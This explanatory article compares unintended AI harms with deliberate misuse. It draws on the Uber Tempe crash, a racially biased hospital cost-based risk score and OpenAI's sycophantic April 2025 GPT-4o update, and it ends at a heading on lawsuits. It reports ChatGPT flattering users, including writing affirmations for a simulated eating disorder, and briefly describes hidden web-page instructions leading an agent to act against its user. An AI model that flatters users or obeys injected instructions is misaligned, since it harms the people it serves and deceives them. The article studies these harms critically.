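# Unintended Harms from Deployed AI and Deliberate Misuse: How They Differ and How They Are Prevented

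## What separates an unintended harm from deliberate misuse

An unintended harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is one that neither its makers nor its users were trying to cause. Deliberate misuse is the use of a system by someone who intends harm or seeks a gain that depends on it. The same system can do harm in both ways. Suppose that a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant with access to customer records. A woman asks about her prescription, the assistant confuses her with another customer of the same name, and she learns that a stranger takes medication for HIV. A week later, a man who knows his former wife's date of birth poses as her, asks which address the pharmacy has on file, and gets it. More accurate matching of names to records would have prevented the first disclosure but not the second, because the assistant had already found the right record when it gave the man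 the address.

The provider is the organisation that develops such a system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the pharmacy chain, and the user is the person who types the question. The person harmed may be none of these. The former wife, for example, could be harmed without ever using the chat.

Errors like the first one are hard to rule out because a machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples, rather than following instructions a programmer wrote as conventional software does. Most current systems use deep learning, in which each example passes through layers of simple processing units. Every connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. When the system gets an example wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After enough adjustments, the weights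 encode patterns that nobody wrote down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts, give the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and whose deeper layers combine them into faces. They write that even the developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour, predict the specific ways it will fail, or show that a given failure will not happen. Some image classifiers mislabel a picture when the lighting in the background changes. The pharmacy's provider could likewise test thousands of questions and never discover what happens when two customers share a name.

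### Accidents, malicious use and structural risk

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In an accident, a designer had some task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. The paper sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective. The objective may be right but too difficult to check often against human judgement, so the system extrapolates badly from a few checks. Or the objective may be right, but the system learns from too little data or from badly chosen data.

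*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility. The robot can do this damage while working as built. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the point to far larger harms, arguing that a system can carry out its assigned task effectively and still bring about what its designers sought to avoid. In this literature, an "accident" is therefore a harm the designers did not want, whether or not the system malfunctioned. The 2016 paper's categories are technical, though, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared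 three of its five problems with real cases to look for what such categories leave out.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) deals with deliberate harm. It defines malicious use loosely, as any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". Its examples include criminals who train machines to hack, attackers who turn consumer drones into weapons, and governments that profile and repress their citizens. The paper contrasts this subject with AI safety research, which it describes as dealing with unintended harm. The terminology was not yet settled, since the paper also calls algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of misuse. It leaves out dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competing groups that cut back on safety to gain an advantage.

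Allan Dafoe, another of the 26, soon returned to that omission in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). He and Zwetsloot observed that AI risks were usually divided into accidents and misuse, and objected that both categories consider only the last step before the harm. The remedy is then either to change a malicious person's motives or access, or to make the engineer of a misbehaving system more careful. They proposed a further category, structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition, so changing one person's behaviour would barely reduce it. They compared it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

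Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of an apparent accident with structural causes is a death in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street at night. Commentators first blamed brittle vision software. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

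The US National Transportation Safety Board announced its findings nine months after that article. The car's sensors first registered Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software then kept changing how it classified her, according to TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, so there was also a technical failure. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that the board voted that the probable cause was the back-up driver's inattention. The board's chairman nevertheless called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. In draft testimony to the US Senate, the National Transportation Safety Board (2019) added that Uber had removed a layer of protection when it deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency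 braking without fully replacing them.

These findings support the claim that the causes lay well upstream of the software. They give weaker support to the idea that no single actor could have made much difference. An attentive driver or a working brake might have saved Herzberg, and the board credits Uber in its testimony with safety improvements after the crash. The board also expresses continuing concern about safety culture at other organisations, as one would expect if the pressures were common to the industry.

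Bengio and colleagues now divide the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse means that people deliberately use a system to cause harm, and a malfunction is a failure or some other unexpected and harmful behaviour. Systemic risks resemble structural risk but are defined by how widely AI is used across society and the economy, and the chapters on them cover jobs and personal autonomy. Bengio and colleagues warn that the categories can overlap, and one of their own examples is both misuse and a malfunction. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an AI agent (a system that takes actions with little supervision) may read them and act against its user's wishes.

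These schemes treat privacy inconsistently. Amodei and colleagues set it aside as a separate problem, while Brundage and colleagues discussed it mainly in terms of surveillance. The *International AI Safety Report* covered it in 2025, then dropped it in 2026 when the report's scope narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### Whose intent, and intent to do what?

All these definitions depend on intention, but the people involved in an event may have different intentions. The man who obtained his former wife's address intended the disclosure, while the provider and the pharmacy did not. His intention alone makes the event deliberate misuse, though it does not show whether the other two took proper care.

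People also confuse intending to use a system with intending the consequences. The pharmacy intended its assistant to read out records but did not intend strangers to hear them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention that helps separate the two. Its test is whether the person would still want to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, he intends to collect it, because he would no longer want to burn the garage if the money were coming regardless. He also intends any intermediate steps that help him get the money. Similarly, an extortionist who cares only about cash still intends the victim's fear, because the fear produces the payment. Uber's engineers did not intend Herzberg's death, because it did nothing to further their plans.

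A person can foresee a harm, or at least a serious chance of it, without wanting it. The pharmacy example illustrates a scale with four positions, based on what the person foresaw and what they were aiming for.

| Position | What the person or organisation knew or wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable | Reasonable care would not have revealed the harm | The assistant mixes up two records because of a flaw that no known test could find |
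| Foreseeable but missed | Reasonable care would have revealed it, but nobody looked | Nobody tested the assistant on customers who share a name |
| Known and accepted | They expected the harm and went ahead for some other reason | Trials showed occasional mix-ups, and the chain launched anyway to save on staff |
| Aimed at | They wanted the harm, or a gain that depended on it | The man asks for the address so that he can find his former wife |

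Different parties to the same event can fall at different points. The man aimed to get the address disclosed, while the pharmacy probably belongs under "foreseeable but missed", since impostors are a familiar problem. Only the last position is deliberate misuse. The other three are all unintended harm, although a company that launches a product knowing it will expose some customers' records has behaved very differently from one that could not have known.

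*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the widest survey of AI risks, defines the distinction differently. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and classifies each by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A risk counts as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", whether or not anyone meant harm, and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. The case of the pharmacy that launched despite the mix-ups in its trials would therefore count as intentional, as would that of the man who tricked the assistant.

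By this measure, 35% of the risks were intentional and 35% unintentional. The database records risks that other writers have warned about, so neither figure counts harms that have happened, and the first is not the share that comes from criminals. Many entries fit neither category. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents that uses the same scheme, illustrates the remaining category, "other", with a system that may infringe people's privacy, intentionally or not, through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws. Slattery and colleagues caution that assigning each risk to a human or an AI system is a simplification, because many risks emerge from the interaction of the two.

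### The case against the distinction

Harms that somebody knew about and accepted are the hardest to classify as either unintended harm or deliberate misuse. They prompted the best-known criticism of the distinction, Krueger's (2023) *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about existential risk ("x-risk"), here the danger that AI leads to human extinction. Krueger argued that "accident" suggests an unpredictable event and so absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. As he wrote in a comment below the post, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He also objected that "misuse" suggests someone intended the outcome, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expected ordinary recklessness instead, from people who would accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

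Several commenters replied that calling something an "accident" does not excuse anyone. John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. In his view, "structural" is the word that excuses everyone, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter gave evidence for Krueger's reading, noting that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it sounds like an excuse.

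Other replies defended the distinction, whatever it is called. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish AI catastrophes that the people who switched on the system intended from those they did not. He said newcomers kept assuming he meant the intended kind, even after he had told them many times that he meant the unintended kind. Rob Bensinger added that if a would-be dictator loses control of his own system, the result belongs with the accidents, because what he wanted to do with it no longer matters. A commenter called zeshen argued that different kinds of harm need different prevention, using guns as the comparison. Safety protocols can stop an actor from firing a real gun in place of a prop, better laws and security can reduce school shootings, and wars call for diplomacy. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns.

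By the end, the two sides were closer than the post's title suggests. Krueger said his main objection was to treating the two terms as a dichotomy, and that "unintentional" would probably be a better word in most cases. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. The argument from prevention still holds, and it is stronger for ordinary harms like the pharmacy's, where creating a better test and creating a better identity check are clearly different tasks. Krueger's point also holds, since calling a harm "unintended" leaves open whether anyone knew of the risk.

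### Harm from intended use

Byrnes described a case that fits neither label. Two countries at war each tell a powerful AI system to win. Both systems follow their generals' instructions, and together they kill everyone. In Byrnes's sense of the word, neither side misused its system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew a historical parallel with the railways of 1914. On one disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped cause the First World War even though the trains ran as their builders intended.

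Harm from intended use occurs when a system works as designed and people use it as its provider intended. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products optimised for engagement, including some companion chatbots, fostered psychological dependence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the erosion of privacy as AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

Such a harm can also be unintended, because the provider may have wanted only the engagement or the sales. But there is no error to correct, as there was in the pharmacy's mix-up, and no impostor to keep out, as there was with the stolen address. Reducing the harm means changing what the product is for or how far people may use it, and the provider may have good commercial reasons not to do either.

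## A hospital risk score that measured cost instead of illness

For years, US hospitals and insurers used a commercial risk score that favoured white patients over sicker Black patients for extra care. The software worked as designed, and there is no sign that anyone wanted this result. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, traced the harm to a single design choice, the quantity that the developers trained the model to predict.

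The score helped select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the people who would benefit most, whom they assume to be those with the greatest needs. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolment. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

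The model calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left race out and trained the model to predict the patient's total medical spending over the following year. They used spending as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for health because insurers record spending precisely and health has no single measure.

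Cost is a reasonable stand-in for illness on average, because sicker people need and receive more care. But it also depends on whether people can get care. Every patient in the study had insurance, yet care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was still $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including distance from clinics, the demands of jobs and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and a distrust of medicine that some studies trace to the Tuskegee syphilis study. They also cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to doctors, accepted more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

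### What the study found

The researchers had the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health records, a combination that outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol.

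To estimate how many places this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is an ideal because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, information no model could have in advance.

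In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models, each on a different target. They built all three in the same way, again without using race, and checked them on a third of the data, which they had held back. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
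|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which also accounted for more of the population's illness. However, it predicted spending less accurately. That might matter to a health system that mainly wants to control its budget, although the paper notes that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They work mostly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital.

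### How an accurate model can choose the wrong patients

In an invented example, Alan and Brian each have four chronic conditions, and Carol has three. Alan and Carol live near a clinic and can take time off work, and patients like them cost $3,000 a year per condition. Brian lives two bus rides away and loses pay when he sees a doctor, and patients like him cost $2,000 a year per condition. The programme has two places.

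| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Carol | 3 | $9,000 | $9,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Brian | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 3 | 1 (tied) |

Carol gets the place, although Brian needed it more and the model predicted every patient's cost exactly. Brian's few appointments and small bills last year are enough to predict small bills this year, even without data on where he lives. He would need to have six conditions to reach Alan's score. In general, a predicted cost of *c* corresponds to *c*/3,000 conditions for patients with good access and *c*/2,000 for patients with poor access, so at any given score the second group has 50% more conditions, a gap that better cost prediction cannot close.

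The model was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had similar average costs. Exact calibration across the two groups requires E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white], where *R* is the score and *Y* is the outcome. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When *Y* was illness, the condition failed at every level of the score. If one group receives less care for the same illness, a model that is equally accurate about both groups' costs must understate that group's illness.

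Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the harm. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", in a 2020 *Nature* article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They object that most of the remaining data already reflect the effects of past discrimination. Adding race would not have helped much here either, because the model predicted cost, and costs at a given score were already almost the same for both groups, which left little error to correct.

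Similar proxies are common outside medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues mention arrests as a measure of crime and supervisors' ratings as a measure of good work. Chatbot developers have used users' approval as a measure of a good answer.

### Why nobody noticed, and whether they should have

In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a US professional body, judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used risk-scoring algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, the target their developers had chosen. By that standard, the score performed well for both groups.

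Counting patients by race would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the score might even have seemed to favour them. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and should have received an even larger share. The problem became visible only when someone compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Patients who missed out would have had little reason to suspect anything, because they never received an offer.

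Doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The strongest evidence that the harm was foreseeable is that researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew this and knew that the model was trained on spending could have predicted the direction of the error. Testing for the error was also feasible. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772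 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The manufacturer's mistake was understandable but foreseeable. Cost was the standard target across the industry, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies used it too. The programmes were partly meant to save money, so predicting which patients would be expensive made sense. On the scale introduced with the pharmacy example, the case belongs under "foreseeable but missed" for the manufacturer, and arguably for hospitals that held the health records needed to check. Evidence that somebody had run the comparison and launched anyway would move it to "known and accepted", but there is little public information about what companies knew. The paper did not name the product, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest US health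 insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

This harm also came from intended use, since hospitals used the score as its maker meant them to. But unlike a chatbot that makes money from its users' dependence, the score could be fixed without giving up its purpose. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same data and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess of 48,772 conditions fell 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the paper describes using the new index in a future version of the product as a goal.

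### Health algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Developers now have better warnings about this error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, for example, includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But even a target that seems to measure illness can depend on access to care. A diagnosis code enters a patient's record only after someone has tested the patient, so a model trained on codes learns to identify the people doctors already tend to diagnose.

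*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) measured the effect for diabetes. It compared a model trained on recorded diagnoses with one trained on blood tests, using each to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis should be tested. Among non-white participants, the diagnosis model caught 32% of undiagnosed cases and the blood-test model caught 89%. The share among white participants did not change. The blood-test model corrected how much testing the non-white group received, but did little to identify which of its members were ill. It chose 74% of the group for testing, against 26% for the diagnosis model, and with either model only about 3% of those chosen had blood sugar in the diabetic range, barely above the group's overall rate of 2.6%.

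Many recent audits examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which some hospitals are testing for emergency triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) surveys these audits and finds that most report bias but differ in what they measure. Auditors often change one detail of a case and check whether the model's answer changes. In five commercial models, swapping the patient's gender changed the triage decision between 9.9% and 43.8% of the time.

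Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang applied this method to teams of language models in *Disparity Laundering*, an October 2026 paper described in SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026). They built 20 teams from five models and four ways of arranging their discussions, and gave them real emergency cases with and without a racial label. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the case as more urgent when the patient was labeled Black, and the other three runs showed no difference. The models in these teams could still pass checks of accuracy and group averages. The difference runs in the opposite direction from the one found in 2019, and changing the label cannot show which urgency rating was right.

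The 2019 score would have passed a word-swap test because it never received the patient's race. Finding its fault required comparing its scores with what later happened to patients. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an emergency-triage audit by UT Southwestern Medical Center that also used outcomes. The researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one in each pair later got worse, and asked models which to see first. Adding one stigmatising detail to the record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. The survey of pain and triage research describes an outcome-based audit in which homelessness, substance use, psychiatric history, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

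Such comparisons need reliable data on who was ill, which is expensive to collect. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) notes that an expert takes 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image, whereas crowd workers can label two everyday photographs a second. Smaller samples may sometimes be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a metric called AEquity to revisit the choice between cost and chronic conditions as the target, and could identify the less biased one from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

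US rules are moving in different directions. A 2024 federal rule requires health providers to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination from AI and other decision tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) confirmed that the rule's core protections survived a court decision against its gender-identity provisions. The following month, however, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its Title VI civil-rights regulations. The regulations had covered practices with a discriminatory effect, such as a score that excludes race but harms Black patients by accident, as well as practices with a discriminatory purpose. Some states still prohibit discriminatory effects, and McGuireWoods (2025) notes that a growing number have laws or regulations aimed at disparate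 impact from AI.

HHS also proposed to stop requiring AI "model cards", in which developers of certified health software disclose details of their predictive tools. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation* reports that the department cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The final rule of October 2026 scaled back the wider package (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), so the proposal does not reliably show what developers must now disclose. Hospitals can demand the information themselves. Runquist's (2026) *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* argues that the leaders who buy these tools have the most direct leverage over them, and offers a pre-purchase audit checklist and sample contract clauses.

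## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot ChatGPT that flattered users, and began withdrawing it four days later. As with the hospital score, the trouble started with a proxy, in this case users' approval as a measure of a good answer. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, some of whom relied on it for advice in a personal crisis. Several families now blame the chatbot for a death.

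The technical name for this behaviour is sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that pursues human approval single-mindedly, for instance by producing answers that look better to the people who rate them without being better. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, the company acknowledged that the update went beyond compliments to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

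### How training on approval rewards agreement

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The rating combines several "reward signals", which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

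The April update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people click based on their first impression of an answer, often before they can find out whether the advice was good. If agreeable answers get more thumbs-up, training makes agreement more likely.

Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight *w*, the total reward is (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval. At *w* = 0.4, the candid answer wins by 0.68 to 0.66. At *w* = 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to push the model towards it. If *w* started at 0.3, two changes that each added 0.1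 would be harmless separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier chats and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

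### The checks it passed and the warnings OpenAI overruled

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault that came from rewarding approval, much as checks based on cost had missed the fault in the hospital score.

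OpenAI's safety testing was better prepared for deliberate misuse than for a model that harmed people by being too agreeable. The company wrote that the tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were already studying emotional reliance.

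Some expert testers who chatted with the model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI went with the good test results over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people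 were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

All of this is OpenAI's own version of events. The company is unusually frank about the decision to launch but says little about who was harmed.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of each of three kinds of distress in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted these shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given earlier that month. For psychosis or mania, the calculation is 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000. The table applies the same method to all three.

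| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three rows cannot be added together because some people show more than one sign. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, since a detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 10,000 would add about 80,000 people to a row. OpenAI warned that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that the numbers could change substantially as its methods improve.

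These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Many people experience psychosis or suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some who do use one will mention their symptoms to it. Showing cause would require at least a comparison with similar people who did not use ChatGPT. The figures also do not measure the effect of the April update, because OpenAI published them in October, when a newer model, GPT-5, was the default.

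They do show how many people a model's mistakes could reach. OpenAI asked mental-health clinicians to compare answers from an updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o in difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. In an automated test on the first topic, it met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version of GPT-5 released in August. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

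### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can show cause more directly because researchers randomly assign people to chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The team also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention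 to clean up "commendable".

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Afterwards, they rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

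| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare the flattering reply with the critical one. In the live chat, the most realistic of the three, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither a more neutral tone nor labelling the reply as AI-generated significantly changed these effects. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more likely to want to return, so Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

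The experiments' main weakness is that they included no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured people's intentions shortly after a single exchange, which may differ from what people later did.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no chatbot and reached a more reassuring result. The study gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who talked to it, those who had leaned in opposite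 directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than their counterparts who had no chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information, and that users accustomed to flattery discount it. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the less sycophantic one, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. This is consistent with Cheng's finding that people prefer flattery to criticism, but it suggests there is a limit to how much flattery they want. The subject matter may also explain some of the difference, because a chatbot can add facts to an investment decision but has heard only one side of a quarrel.

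*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examined how a false belief can grow, using a task in which people had to discover a hidden rule. Someone who suspects that the rule is "rising even numbers" will grow more confident after seeing 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12, even if the rule is just "rising numbers". Much like such examples, the default behaviour of a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

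This can happen even to someone who reasons correctly. Suppose a woman thinks a theory has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. She believes the chatbot agrees with true theories 80% of the time and with false ones 20% of the time, so each agreement should multiply the odds by four. After three agreements, the odds are 64 to 9, or about 88%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence, and her estimate should still be 10%.

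*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this process with simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly. Making these users aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic greatly reduced the rate of "catastrophic spiraling" but did not eliminate it. They easily detected extreme flattery, so moderate flattery could be harder to guard against. Because the users were simulated and none of the experiments tested people in a mental-health crisis, the results cannot show whether a chatbot contributed to any particular death.

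### The lawsuits against OpenAI

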